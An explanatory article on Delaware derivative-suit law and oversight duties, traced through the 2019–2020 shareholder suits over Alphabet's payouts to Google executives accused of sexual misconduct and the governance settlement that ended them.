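# Shareholder derivative suits and Alphabet's board, from executive misconduct to AI risk

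## How shareholders sue a board on the company's behalf

A shareholder derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings in a company's name, usually against the company's own directors or officers. The claim belongs to the company, so any money recovered goes to the company. These suits exist because directors normally decide whether a company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. Much of the American law on these suits comes from Delaware, where a large share of US public companies are incorporated. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist court, hears them without a jury.

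Alphabet, the parent company of Google and a leading developer of artificial intelligence, has faced several derivative suits. The best known began in January 2019, over payouts to Google executives accused of sexual misconduct. It ended in 2020, when Alphabet promised to change its governance and spend $310 million on diversity programmes. Whether shareholders could also use a derivative suit to make the board address the dangers of AI depends mostly on general rules of corporate law that predate the technology.

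### Who sues whom

William and Sandra Stone owned shares in AmSouth, an Alabama banking company that paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004, mainly because employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), the Stones sued fifteen present and former directors on AmSouth's behalf. AmSouth was a "nominal defendant", accused of nothing. The court needs the company as a party so that the result binds it and it can receive any money recovered. If the Stones had won, the directors would have paid AmSouth, and the Stones would have gained only through any rise in the value of their shares.

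In a securities class action, by contrast, investors who traded at a price distorted by misleading statements sue for their own losses, usually with the company as the main defendant, and the company or its insurers pay them. The same events can lead to both a class action and a derivative suit. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a new share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders brought a class action over directors' duties, not misleading statements, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Facebook had by then spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then filed a derivative suit to recover that money for Facebook.

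### What directors owe, and what courts forgive

Directors of a Delaware company owe it two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to act prudently, and only gross negligence breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. A judge who applies it examines how the board reached a decision and does not reassess the decision itself. Chancellor Allen (1996) wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that even a decision a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" gives no ground for liability if the board's process was rational or the board was trying in good faith to serve the company. He reasoned that investors who spread their money over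 many companies want each company to take risks, and that directors would approve fewer risks if they had to pay personally for those that looked imprudent afterwards. He also thought that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors.

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law also lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Most large public companies have such a clause. If a shareholder of one of these companies seeks only money from the directors and can show only carelessness, even gross carelessness, the shareholder loses at the first hearing.

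Plaintiffs therefore plead bad faith, meaning that directors knowingly or deliberately disregarded their duties. They must then show what the directors knew or intended, which is much harder than showing that they made a poor decision.

### The oversight claim

Shareholders sometimes allege that the board did nothing while employees broke the law. Lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim after Allen's opinion in the Caremark case. Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million following investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors to recover the loss for the company.

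The leading precedent, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), favoured the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing without cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that directors cannot oversee a company without information, and that federal sentencing guidelines now gave companies strong incentives to detect their own violations. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate, and that failing to do so might make them liable for losses from breaches of the law.

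Allen then set the bar for liability very high. If directors did not know of the wrongdoing, he wrote, "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He treated the level of detail in the reporting as a matter of business judgment. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" and thought the difficulty benefited shareholders, because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards. Nothing close to such a failure had occurred at Caremark, which had an internal audit plan, an ethics handbook and a board committee that reviewed compliance.

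Allen wrote this in an opinion approving a settlement, so he never had to apply his test to a contested case. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Justice Holland, writing for the court, moved oversight from the duty of care, where Allen had placed it, to the duty of loyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting loyally. A Section 102(b)(7) charter clause therefore cannot excuse a true oversight failure.

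*Stone* gives the claim two branches. Under the first, directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". Suppose a company makes insulin pumps, and its directors know that the law requires it to report device failures to a regulator. For six years they never put device safety on an agenda, assign it to a committee or ask management for reports on it. Patients die, and the company pays heavy fines.

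On the second branch, the directors did set up a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Suppose a ferry company's board receives a safety report every quarter. Three reports in a row state that crews are signing off hull inspections, which the law requires, without carrying them out. The directors read the reports and do nothing, and a ferry sinks. Those reports are what lawyers call red flags: warnings that reached the directors and pointed to wrongdoing or serious danger. (Both companies are invented.)

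Under either branch the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. AmSouth's case shows how hard this is to prove. The federal agency that enforces the reporting rules had concluded that the bank's compliance programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". But AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the programme each quarter. The Stones conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. Holland wrote that their complaint sought "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith", and the court upheld its dismissal.

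Shareholders have since had some success in suits over risks central to a company's business, as in *Marchand* (2019) and *Boeing* (2021), but the standard has not softened. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represented Boeing, report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court still required an "intentional dereliction of duty" or a "conscious disregard" of known responsibilities when it dismissed a newer suit against Boeing's directors in August 2026. AI seems unlikely to change the standard either. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that when boards rely on AI systems to monitor compliance, the test is still directors' good faith, and only the evidence for it will look different.

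### The stages of a suit

**Inspection demand.** A derivative complaint must contain specific facts about what directors did and knew, and the shareholder has to supply them before the court will order the other side to hand over evidence. Shareholders therefore often begin with an inspection demand, a request for company records, such as board minutes, under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. (Amendments that reached the legislature in February 2025, which Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review* (2025) mentions, have since narrowed this right.)

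The records a shareholder obtains can defeat the shareholder's case. The Stones used Section 220 to obtain AmSouth's policy against money laundering, and its date showed that the board had adopted it four months before the bank learned it was under criminal investigation. Ervine (2026) observes in *Duty of Oversight* that records of a careful board process may persuade a shareholder's lawyers not to sue.

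**Demand on the board.** The company's legal claims are for its directors to manage, so a shareholder must either ask the board to sue or explain in detail why asking would be pointless. If the shareholder asks and the board says no, the suit can proceed only if the refusal was wrongful. Plaintiffs with an oversight claim usually skip the request and try to show what lawyers call demand futility. Since *Zuckerberg* in 2021, Delaware courts have put three questions about each director in turn:

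1. Did this director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Is this director substantially likely to be liable on any of the claims?
3. Does this director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability?

A "yes" to any question disqualifies a director. If the court disqualifies at least half the board, the shareholder may sue without the board's consent.

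The Facebook case shows how this works at a company with a controlling founder. Facebook had nine directors. It did not argue that Zuckerberg and two others could judge the matter impartially, and the pension fund conceded that another two could. The fund therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four, and it failed. One of them, Reed Hastings, ran Netflix, which bought advertising from Facebook, but the fund had not shown that the advertising mattered much to Netflix. The fund described another, Peter Thiel, as Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not think that was enough. It added that a director who favours founder control may sincerely believe that such control makes companies more valuable.

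For oversight claims, the second question usually matters most. It effectively makes the shareholder argue the main issue at the start of the case, by giving specific reasons to think that at least half the directors acted in bad faith. The shareholder can draw only on public information and whatever the inspection demand produced. The Stones' suit ended at this stage.

**Special litigation committee.** A shareholder who is allowed to sue without the board's consent can still lose control of the suit. The board may appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors, which can investigate the claims and then pursue them, settle them or ask the court to end the case. In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Quillen, that a shareholder has no absolute right to continue over the company's objection. But the committee can end a properly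 begun suit only if the trial court agrees, according to *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a law review note on the case.

The court's review, known as the Zapata test, has two steps. First, the judge examines whether the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusions. The company bears the burden of proof, according to the passage of *Zapata* quoted in Justia's text of *Kaplan v. Wyatt*, and the shareholder may get limited access to evidence. If the committee passes, the judge may then use the court's own business judgment to decide whether the suit should end. This second step is optional, according to an opinion published by FindLaw.

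Committees do get suits dismissed. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court analyzes SLC independence* (2022) describes a case in which a shareholder named Diep challenged the committee's independence and the quality of its investigation, but the Court of Chancery still granted the committee's motion to dismiss. By then, every defendant except a private investment firm had settled.

**Settlement and court approval.** A court must approve the settlement of a derivative suit, because the settlement also bars every other shareholder from bringing the same claims. Judges get little help in assessing it. Allen remarked that both sides inevitably support the settlement and that objectors with lawyers are rare. Delaware's Rule 23.1, as reproduced by State Rules, requires a hearing. The judge must find, among other things, that the shareholder and the lawyers represented the company adequately, that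 other shareholders had proper notice and that the two sides bargained at arm's length. The court may also let an objector take over the case. In *Caremark*, Allen asked whether the settlement was fair to the company and its absent shareholders, given how strong the claims were.

A court may approve a settlement even if its reforms are minor, as *Caremark* shows. The shareholders first proposed that directors who were also officers give up stock options, but they dropped that demand during negotiations. The remaining terms were governance terms, meaning promises about committees, reporting lines and policies: a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year, a board discussion of health care regulation every six months, and a ban on paying for referrals. Allen did not find the changes "very significant", partly because the company already had a working compliance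 committee. He approved them anyway because the claims the shareholders were giving up were "extremely weak".

The judge must also approve the lawyers' fee. Allen gave the most weight to the benefit to the company, then considered factors such as the strength of the claims, the complexity of the work and the risk that the lawyers would earn nothing. The lawyers had asked for $1,025,000, and he awarded them $816,000, which was their normal hourly charges plus 15%, as well as $53,000 in expenses. Lawyers can earn a fee even from a settlement that brings the company no money, which helps explain why plaintiffs accept governance terms when the claim for damages looks weak.

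### Why the route matters at Alphabet

These rules all apply to Alphabet, which is still a Delaware corporation. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), its certificate of incorporation and bylaws require it to indemnify its directors "to the fullest extent permitted by Delaware law". Shareholders would not avoid Delaware's rules by suing in a federal court elsewhere. The law firm Simpson Thacher points out that under *Burks v. Lasker*, a 1979 US Supreme Court decision, federal courts follow state law on whether independent directors may end a derivative suit.

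Shareholders have almost no chance of changing Alphabet by vote if its founders object. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares ten, while Class C shares normally carry none. On April 6, 2026, Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, for a total of 52.7% from about 11% of the voting shares. A share offering later that year hardly changed the balance, with Class B holding 58.83% of the voting power after the sale, according to a prospectus from Alphabet (2026). The proposals at the June 2026 annual meeting, which Boardroom Alpha (2026) lists, included one for equal voting rights and one on board oversight of AI. The board opposed every shareholder proposal, and Page and Brin could defeat any of them without anyone else's votes.

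Shareholders can bring a derivative suit without a vote. Delaware sets no minimum stake, and the Stones were two individual shareholders. A shareholder must have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong and must keep it, because the right to sue goes with the shares, as the law firm Morris James notes. Allen's remark that unhappy shareholders should have elected other directors carries little weight at a company where two people can decide every election. But Delaware courts have not relaxed the requirements for derivative suits for that reason, and Zuckerberg also controlled a majority of Facebook's votes.

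The founders' votes still matter indirectly, because they determine who sits on the board that a court would examine. Alphabet has ten directors, so a shareholder would have to disqualify five. The company classes seven as independent; the other three are Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Even if a court disqualified all three, the shareholder would have to make a separate case against each of two more directors.

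## The suits over payouts to Google executives accused of sexual misconduct

On October 25, 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package in 2014 after finding a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Employees walked out of Google offices around the world on November 1, and shareholders began suing in January 2019.

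The lead shareholders set out their allegations in the *Consolidated Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2019). When the parties sought approval of a settlement, Judge Brian Walsh of Santa Clara County Superior Court summarised the allegations in his *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020) but made no findings about whether they were true. Rubin and the other individual defendants denied them, according to the parties' *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020).

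### What the shareholders alleged

According to the shareholders, Rubin began a relationship with a subordinate in 2012, and she ended it the following year. She alleged that Rubin coerced her into oral sex at a hotel in March 2013, and she filed a complaint in 2014. That August, with Google's investigation well under way, Larry Page, then the chief executive, proposed giving Rubin stock worth $150 million. The board's compensation committee, made up of John Doerr, Ram Shriram and Paul Otellini, was supposed to approve such awards. Citing board minutes and emails that Alphabet had given them, the shareholders alleged that Page made the decision himself and obtained "rubber-stamp approval" from the committee afterwards.

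Google's investigators found the complaint credible. The shareholders alleged that Page, Sergey Brin, seven other directors and the chief legal officer, David Drummond, then agreed that Page should ask Rubin to resign. None of the new stock would vest until July 2015, so Google could have fired Rubin for cause, paid him nothing and called in a $14 million loan for his beach house in Japan. Instead the compensation committee approved $90 million in cash and let him delay repaying the loan. Rubin left on October 31, 2014, and Page publicly wished him "all the best with what's next". Google later invested millions of dollars in his next venture.

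In 2015 an employee said that Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search division, had groped her at an off-site event. Google's investigators found no witnesses but thought her account credible, and the company let him resign. On January 10, 2016, Laszlo Bock, the head of human resources, asked the compensation committee to approve an exit package of $35 million to $45 million, copying Page and Sundar Pichai, by then Google's chief executive. The committee members approved it within hours, in one-line emails. Uber hired Singhal as its head of engineering about a year later, then fired him in February 2017 for not disclosing the allegation.

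The shareholders presented these payouts as part of a "culture of concealment". After the Times report, Alphabet disclosed 48 other cases of sexual harassment from the previous two years and said none had involved severance pay. The shareholders took this as evidence that the company dismissed junior staff but paid senior men to leave quietly. After the walkout, Google agreed to stop forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration and to improve its investigations. The shareholders objected that it had no plan to recover money from executives facing accusations that investigators had found credible, or to penalise the directors who had approved the payments.

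They added a different complaint about Google+, the company's social network. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software bug dating from 2015 had let outside developers see profile information that users had marked as private. Tests over two weeks found that the bug had exposed the data of 496,951 users to as many as 438 applications. Google deleted its activity logs every two weeks, so it could not reliably identify everyone affected or tell whether anyone had misused the data.

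Legal and policy staff wrote a memo advising against telling users about the bug, partly because disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google was already under a 20-year consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission over an earlier social network, Google Buzz. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug on October 8, 2018, and reported that Pichai had known of the plan not to notify users. The shareholders asked the court to infer that the board's audit committee had also known.

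### Suits in three court systems

Two pension funds, the Northern California Pipe Trades Pension Plan and Teamsters Local 272's fund, filed the first suit in a California state court on January 9, 2019. James Martin, an individual shareholder, sued the next day. Other shareholders brought five suits in federal court between January 18 and March 11, some of which also claimed violations of federal securities law. In May the Irving Firemen's Relief and Retirement Fund sued in Delaware. Several New York City pension funds had already sued there, but they dropped that case to refile in California and left the litigation in November.

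The dates mattered because Delaware courts usually allow three years for claims of this kind. The first suit was filed one day short of three years after the Singhal approval, but more than four years after Rubin left. The shareholders argued that the time limit did not bar their claims or, alternatively, that it had been paused. They would probably have needed to rely on the alleged concealment to get past the time limit on the Rubin claim, which involved the largest sum.

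In May 2019 the California court combined the cases before it and put the two pension funds and Martin in charge of the combined case. By then these lead shareholders had used inspection demands to obtain 1,900 pages of internal documents, including board and committee minutes, emails, exit agreements and questionnaires completed by directors. These documents made their complaint much more specific than the press reports. Without them, the shareholders could hardly have alleged how Page awarded the stock or that committee members approved Singhal's package in one-line emails.

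Their combined complaint, filed on August 16, 2019, made four claims:

- **Breach of fiduciary duty.** The directors and officers had put other interests ahead of the company's and had failed to act in good faith.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Defendants had received benefits at Alphabet's expense that they should not keep.
- **Corporate waste.** Alphabet had given away money without receiving anything of reasonable value in return.
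- **Abuse of control.** Page, Brin, Doerr and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive, had misused their power over the company. The shareholders brought this claim only against those four.

The lead shareholders had not asked the board to sue, and argued that such a demand would have been futile. AP7, a Swedish state pension fund, asked the board to act in February 2019 and sued in March, alleging that the board had refused. The court let AP7 keep a separate complaint for the early stages of the case.

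No court decided whether asking Alphabet's board to sue would have been futile, or whether the directors had breached their duties. In Delaware, the defendants asked the court to pause the Irving suit because the California case raised the same issues. The court refused, but in September 2019 it granted a pause so that Alphabet's special litigation committee could investigate, as the committee had requested. In California, the parties agreed to postpone the defendants' response until December 13, 2019, and later extended that deadline to allow settlement talks. The defendants never had to file a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss. The federal court paused its cases in February 2020 to await the result in California.

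### Payout decisions and oversight failures

The shareholders' complaint combined claims that Delaware law treats differently from one another, and Delaware law would have governed the directors' duties even in a California court. Page proposed a stock grant, and the compensation committee approved two exit packages. Because these were decisions, the shareholders had to overcome the business judgment rule to challenge them, by showing that the directors had acted in bad faith, served an interest other than the company's, or wasted its money.

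The shareholders' best evidence concerned how the directors decided. Approving up to $45 million by one-line email suggests haste, but haste alone points to carelessness, and a charter clause can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Page's alleged decision to award $150 million in stock to a man under investigation, without waiting for the committee, is harder to explain that way.

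The directors had a possible defence to the claim of waste. The exit agreements restricted Rubin, who had built Android, and Singhal, who had run the search engine, from working for competitors. The special litigation committee later asked pay specialists at its law firm what those restrictions were worth. If the directors paid partly to keep the two men away from rivals, Alphabet got something for its money, although that would not explain why the directors had to pay so much or keep the reasons private.

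The shareholders alleged in their oversight claim that the board had persistently failed to adopt adequate policies for preventing, investigating and punishing harassment. This claim fitted the first branch of the oversight test poorly, because Google had a system for receiving employees' complaints, investigating them and reaching conclusions. Its investigators had sided with the women who complained about Rubin and Singhal.

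The shareholders had a stronger argument under the second branch, ignoring red flags. Directors who learned in 2014 that one senior executive had probably abused a subordinate, and in 2016 that another had probably groped a colleague, had some warning of a wider problem. But the company had also removed both men. The shareholders mainly objected to the terms on which the men left and to the silence about why, so their argument was again about decisions rather than ignored warnings.

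The Google+ claim looked more like a conventional oversight case, because the consent decree put the company under specific legal obligations on privacy. The shareholders had difficulty proving what the directors knew. Their evidence pointed to Pichai, who was a director of Alphabet as well as Google's chief executive. For the rest of the board, they relied on an inference about the audit committee.

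### The special litigation committee

Alphabet's board approved draft resolutions for a special litigation committee on February 28, 2019, and ratified the final version in April. It chose two outside directors, Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather, and gave them the board's full authority over the claims. The two directors hired Cravath, Swaine & Moore and a Delaware law firm. Between May and December 2019, they and their lawyers reviewed more than 40,000 documents, including emails from 29 people's files. Cravath interviewed 19 people, among them the surviving members of the compensation committee from the relevant years and the company's most senior executives.

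The committee also took over a review of Google's harassment policies that the board had started after the walkout, and widened it to cover retaliation and equal pay. It approved a set of changes, which later became part of the settlement.

On December 9, 2019, Cravath told the shareholders' lawyers the committee had concluded that their claims, in the words of Santa Clara County Superior Court, "did not amount to colorable claims that were in Alphabet's best interests to pursue". (A colorable claim is one plausible enough to deserve a hearing.) The committee still recommended mediation to settle all the suits together. In January 2020, Cravath spent several hours presenting the findings to the shareholders' lawyers and taking them through internal emails and minutes.

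The committee could instead have asked a court to end the litigation, but it would then have had to pass the Zapata test. Its independence was open to question because both members were defendants in the litigation they were investigating. Ferguson had a strong response to that concern because he joined the board in mid-2016, after both payouts.

Mather's position was more difficult because the shareholders had named her among the directors who agreed that Page should ask Rubin to resign. If they were right, she was investigating a decision she had taken part in. The committee argued that she had never sat on the compensation committee, and that nothing indicated anyone had briefed the full board on the harassment investigations at the time.

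They also pointed to her seat on the board of Veem, a payments company in which Alphabet's venture capital fund and an entity linked to Doerr had invested. That connection seems weaker. The Alphabet fund's stake was $2 million, and the committee maintained that the shares Mather received from Veem were immaterial compared with her other income.

The shareholders thought the whole board was compromised, so no committee of its members could have reassured them. They argued that asking the board to sue would have been futile because every director faced a substantial likelihood of liability, most had abandoned their duties, most lacked independence, and Page and Brin controlled the board. The board had eleven directors when the first suit began, so the shareholders had to disqualify six.

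Some were plausible candidates. Page had proposed the stock grant. Doerr and Shriram had sat on the committee that approved Rubin's package. Pichai worked under Page, had talked to Singhal about the allegation and had reportedly been briefed on the Google+ plan. Brin was a co-founder and had allegedly agreed to how Rubin's exit was handled. Schmidt was still a technical adviser to the company, and the abuse of control claim named him.

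The case against the other directors was weaker. The founders' votes could remove any director, but the Delaware Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on Facebook suggests that voting control does not by itself make other directors unable to judge a founder fairly. If Schmidt or Brin had passed the test, the shareholders would have needed to disqualify someone like Mather or the chairman, John Hennessy, against whom the main allegation was joining in the decision to let Rubin resign.

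### McDonald's and the duties of officers

Delaware judges had decided very little about harassment and directors' duties when Alphabet settled. In 2023 the Court of Chancery issued three rulings in a suit over McDonald's, where the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had allegedly encouraged a culture of harassment and harassed an employee himself. McCormick (2026) recounts the rulings in detail in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*.

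In the first ruling, the court held that officers, and not only directors, owe a duty of oversight. It also held that Fairhurst could have breached the duty of loyalty through his own harassment, because a person who harasses staff is not acting to serve the company. In the second, it dismissed the claim against the directors. They had probably seen red flags, but they had responded within a month with steps that included rewriting the harassment policy, bringing in outside advisers and setting up a hotline. In the third, the court dismissed the case against Fairhurst too, even though it had found the claim against him sound. Because the second ruling meant the directors faced no serious threat of liability, they were entitled to decide whether McDonald's should sue him.

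The first ruling would have helped Alphabet's shareholders. Bock held the same kind of job as Fairhurst, and Drummond was the chief legal officer, so both could have owed oversight duties as officers. The reasoning about Fairhurst's own conduct could have extended to Rubin and Singhal, who were also defendants and senior executives. But as Fairhurst's case shows, such claims fail unless the shareholder can also disqualify enough of the board.

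Like the directors of McDonald's, Alphabet's directors could point to changes in policy, but Alphabet made most of them only after the Times report, four years after Rubin left. McDonald's had halved Fairhurst's bonus after the holiday party where he allegedly harassed an employee, whereas Google's directors had approved large payments to the accused men.

### The eXp ruling of January 2026

In January 2026, the Court of Chancery allowed a harassment-based oversight claim involving eXp World Holdings, a real estate brokerage that operates mainly online, to proceed. A Los Angeles public pension fund alleged that two of the company's top agents, Michael Bjorkman and David Golden, had drugged and raped other agents at company events for years while the board did almost nothing. The fund's lawyers said in a statement carried by Business Wire that they believed this was the first harassment-based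 oversight claim the court had upheld.

eXp pays agents a share of the revenue earned by people they recruit, directly or through others. Bjorkman and Golden were both in the recruitment line of Glenn Sanford, the founder, chairman and chief executive, so Sanford profited from their sales. According to the fund, Sanford agreed to dismiss Bjorkman in 2020 but kept Golden, because another leading agent had threatened to leave and take about a fifth of the company's agents with him. Bjorkman went on receiving revenue payments.

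The reports continued in October 2020, when an agent sent three executives, one of them a director, an eleven-page memo describing the assaults. In April 2022 another agent emailed several directors, and a fellow director relayed outside lawyers' advice to commission an independent investigation. The board had eXp employees investigate instead, and the director who had raised the alarm was not renominated. eXp did not suspend Golden until February 2023, the day after four agents sued the company in federal court and days after he had qualified for continuing payments.

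Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, separated active wrongdoing from failures of oversight. She held that Sanford could be liable for the first. If he had concealed the assaults from other directors and pushed out the one who spoke up, he had been disloyal, whatever his motive. The claim against the other directors was an oversight claim based on red flags, and she worked through three points:

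1. It was reasonable to infer that the board knew of the problem before April 2022. The minutes did not mention it, but McCormick found it hard to believe that nobody had told the directors about a viral post or why the company had dismissed a leading agent.
2. The April 2022 email was a red flag. It described drugging as part of the company's culture, named people and identified events. A board that found it vague could have asked for details.
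3. The board's responses were so weak that they suggested bad faith. Directors get wide latitude in how they respond to a warning, but an effort made only for show, with deliberate delay and concealment alongside it, does not count.

McCormick had to assume the fund's allegations were true, so her ruling shows what a shareholder must plead, not what the directors did. She did not have to decide how serious a risk the assaults posed to the business because the defendants conceded the point.

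The fund also argued that Sanford and his allies, who held enough shares to control any vote, owed a duty of oversight as controlling shareholders. McCormick rejected this, reasoning that controllers who feared liability for doing nothing would start second-guessing the board. Page and Brin's voting power would therefore not make them liable for failing to step in, though they could still be liable for what they did or ignored as directors and officers.

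The other part, on demand futility, favours shareholders. McCormick held that a director faces a "substantial likelihood" of liability if the shareholder pleads a valid claim with specific facts, even without showing that the claim will probably succeed. She also disqualified a director who earned two-thirds of her income from eXp, because Sanford could end her contract. By the same logic, a judge could have disqualified Pichai, whose job in early 2019 depended on Page.

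Alphabet's shareholders would still have had a weaker oversight claim than eXp's. Google investigated the complaints promptly, believed the women and removed both men, while eXp's directors left an accused rapist in place. The shareholders' account of Rubin's exit also gave Page no financial interest comparable to Sanford's cut of the agents' sales. They would have done better to argue active disloyalty. They alleged that Page and other directors knew why Rubin was leaving, paid him $90 million that they did not owe and let the public think he was leaving in good standing. McCormick treated concealment of wrongdoing as disloyal in itself, and a judge following her might well have let that claim proceed, if it was not too late. That makes the special litigation committee's view that the claims were barely worth a hearing look harsher, although the committee had seen evidence that the public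 has not.

Delaware judges disagree on how far the duty of loyalty extends to sexual misconduct. In December 2025, six weeks before the eXp ruling, Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a suit against Christopher Lundgren, an officer and director of the credit repair company Credit Glory. New York courts had held the company liable for about $1.6 million over his harassment of employees, and its co-founder Alex Brola wanted Lundgren to repay it. Will held that harassment by a director or officer is not automatically a breach of fiduciary duty, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Holds That Fiduciary’s Personal Misconduct Involving Corporation’s Employees Does Not* (2025). She reasoned that employment law governs personal misconduct at work, while corporate law covers matters such as managing company assets and the "oversight of enterprise level risks", as quoted by Morris James (2026).

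McCormick answered each of Will's arguments. She pointed out that the victims' claims compensate them for their own harm, whereas a derivative suit recovers the company's separate loss from the person who caused it. *When Does an Officer’s Sexual Harassment of Employees Constitute a Fiduciary Breach?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), written soon after the eXp ruling, described the law as "in flux". Brola appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court could use the case to resolve the split, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exec Harassment Derivative ‘Earthquake’ Meets Delaware Justices* (2026).

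In a case like Alphabet's, the disagreement matters most for claims against the accused executives. Under Will's approach, Alphabet could not recover from Rubin or Singhal merely for harassing colleagues. Her approach would help the directors less, because they were accused of misusing company money and hiding the reason, and both judges treat the handling of company assets as a matter for corporate law.

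## Terms and approval of the 2020 settlement

After the special litigation committee recommended mediation in December 2019, several shareholders sent Alphabet detailed lists of the reforms they wanted in return for dropping their claims.

### Bargaining over the terms

James Kleinberg, a retired judge, mediated the settlement talks in San Francisco on January 22 and 23, 2020. Twenty-two shareholders eventually joined the settlement, too many to negotiate together, so Kleinberg had each side form a small working group. Francis Bottini and Julie Reiser, whose firms led the California case, were in the shareholders' group with two other lawyers. The lawyers in the Delaware suit sent their own proposals in February.

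A third day of mediation, on February 25 in Palo Alto, also ended without a deal. The two groups kept trading offers, and on April 20 the parties agreed to a memorandum of understanding. The *Joint Declaration of Francis A. Bottini, Jr. and Julie Goldsmith Reiser* (2020) describes how the shareholders' lawyers then checked what they had agreed to. They interviewed a lawyer from Cravath about the committee's independence and read more than 5,300 further pages of documents. They had read only 1,900 pages before April, so they settled the main terms after seeing about a quarter of the pages they eventually reviewed, although the committee had also presented its findings to them. The parties signed the final agreement on August 20 and made it public on September 25.

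Many of the reforms were policy changes that the special litigation committee had already approved. On January 17, five days before the mediation began, the committee's side presented these changes as ready "for inclusion in any resolution". The shareholders' lawyers negotiated revisions to some of them, then won further governance terms and a new advisory council.

The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* does not identify which promises resulted from the suits, but many are to "continue" or "maintain" something, which suggests that some of the practices already existed. Google had already ended forced arbitration for its own staff, and it made most of the promised policy changes during the settlement talks. Alphabet nevertheless acknowledged that the shareholders and their lawyers had been "a substantial and material factor" in the reforms. The lawyers needed such an acknowledgment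 to justify a fee, so it is weak evidence of what the suits achieved.

### New duties for the board's committees

The audit committee became the Audit and Compliance Committee. Alphabet promised to add legal and regulatory compliance, including data privacy, to the committee's charter and to have the committee hold four extra meetings a year on those subjects. Google's heads of compliance and investigations gained a formal reporting line to the committee, which they could use even when a concern involved a senior executive. Google also promised to tell employees that they could report allegations against its top executives directly to the committee.

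Every quarter the committee would receive a report on management's compliance work and an update from a new "rapid response" team, which would handle the most serious allegations, such as sexual assault, and certain cases involving senior executives. The committee would then report on compliance to the full board each quarter.

Google also agreed to revise how it decides which incidents are serious enough to report to the committee, using hypothetical scenarios to set the threshold in advance. This term responded to the Google+ bug. The special litigation committee concluded that management had broken no law by not telling the board about the bug earlier, and that under newer procedures the board would hear of such a problem.

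The compensation committee, which had approved the packages for Andy Rubin and Amit Singhal, received an explicit mandate to oversee management's efforts to keep the workplace free of harassment, discrimination and retaliation. It would receive data on complaints and their resolution, and report to the board once a year. If the company found that a senior executive had committed serious misconduct of this kind, the committee would have to tell the full board about the allegations and its decision on that person's pay. It would keep reporting on the executive's pay for three more years. Had this rule been in place when Rubin left, directors outside the committee would probably have known why he was leaving and what he would receive.

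The board's nominating committee agreed to review the membership of every board committee each year and to consider every three years whether to replace each chair. John Doerr, who chaired the compensation committee, would have come up for such a review. But Alphabet promised only to consider rotation, so a chair could stay indefinitely. Directors would also take harassment training and, every other year, training in their legal duties.

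These terms could both hurt and help a later oversight claim. A shareholder would struggle to argue that Alphabet's board had no system for monitoring legal compliance, because the court-approved settlement gave it one, with a schedule of meetings. But regular reports create records that a shareholder may be able to obtain, and directors who receive a written warning cannot easily deny knowing about it. The new duties concern harassment, privacy and compliance with the law, with no mention of AI or the safety of Google's products.

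### Exit packages, stock sales and secrecy

Google promised to keep refusing severance to anyone it dismissed for sexual harassment, sexual misconduct or retaliation. It would also refuse severance to anyone who left while under investigation for such conduct, and it would not let either group receive unvested stock early. If management believed that extraordinary circumstances, such as a contract, required severance anyway, the board would have to review the case first. Google could still pay any compensation it legally owed.

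These rules might not have stopped Rubin's $90 million payout. Google had finished investigating him and asked him to resign instead of dismissing him, so a board could argue that he was neither under investigation nor dismissed. The natural reply is that a resignation the company demands is effectively a dismissal, but the agreement does not settle this.

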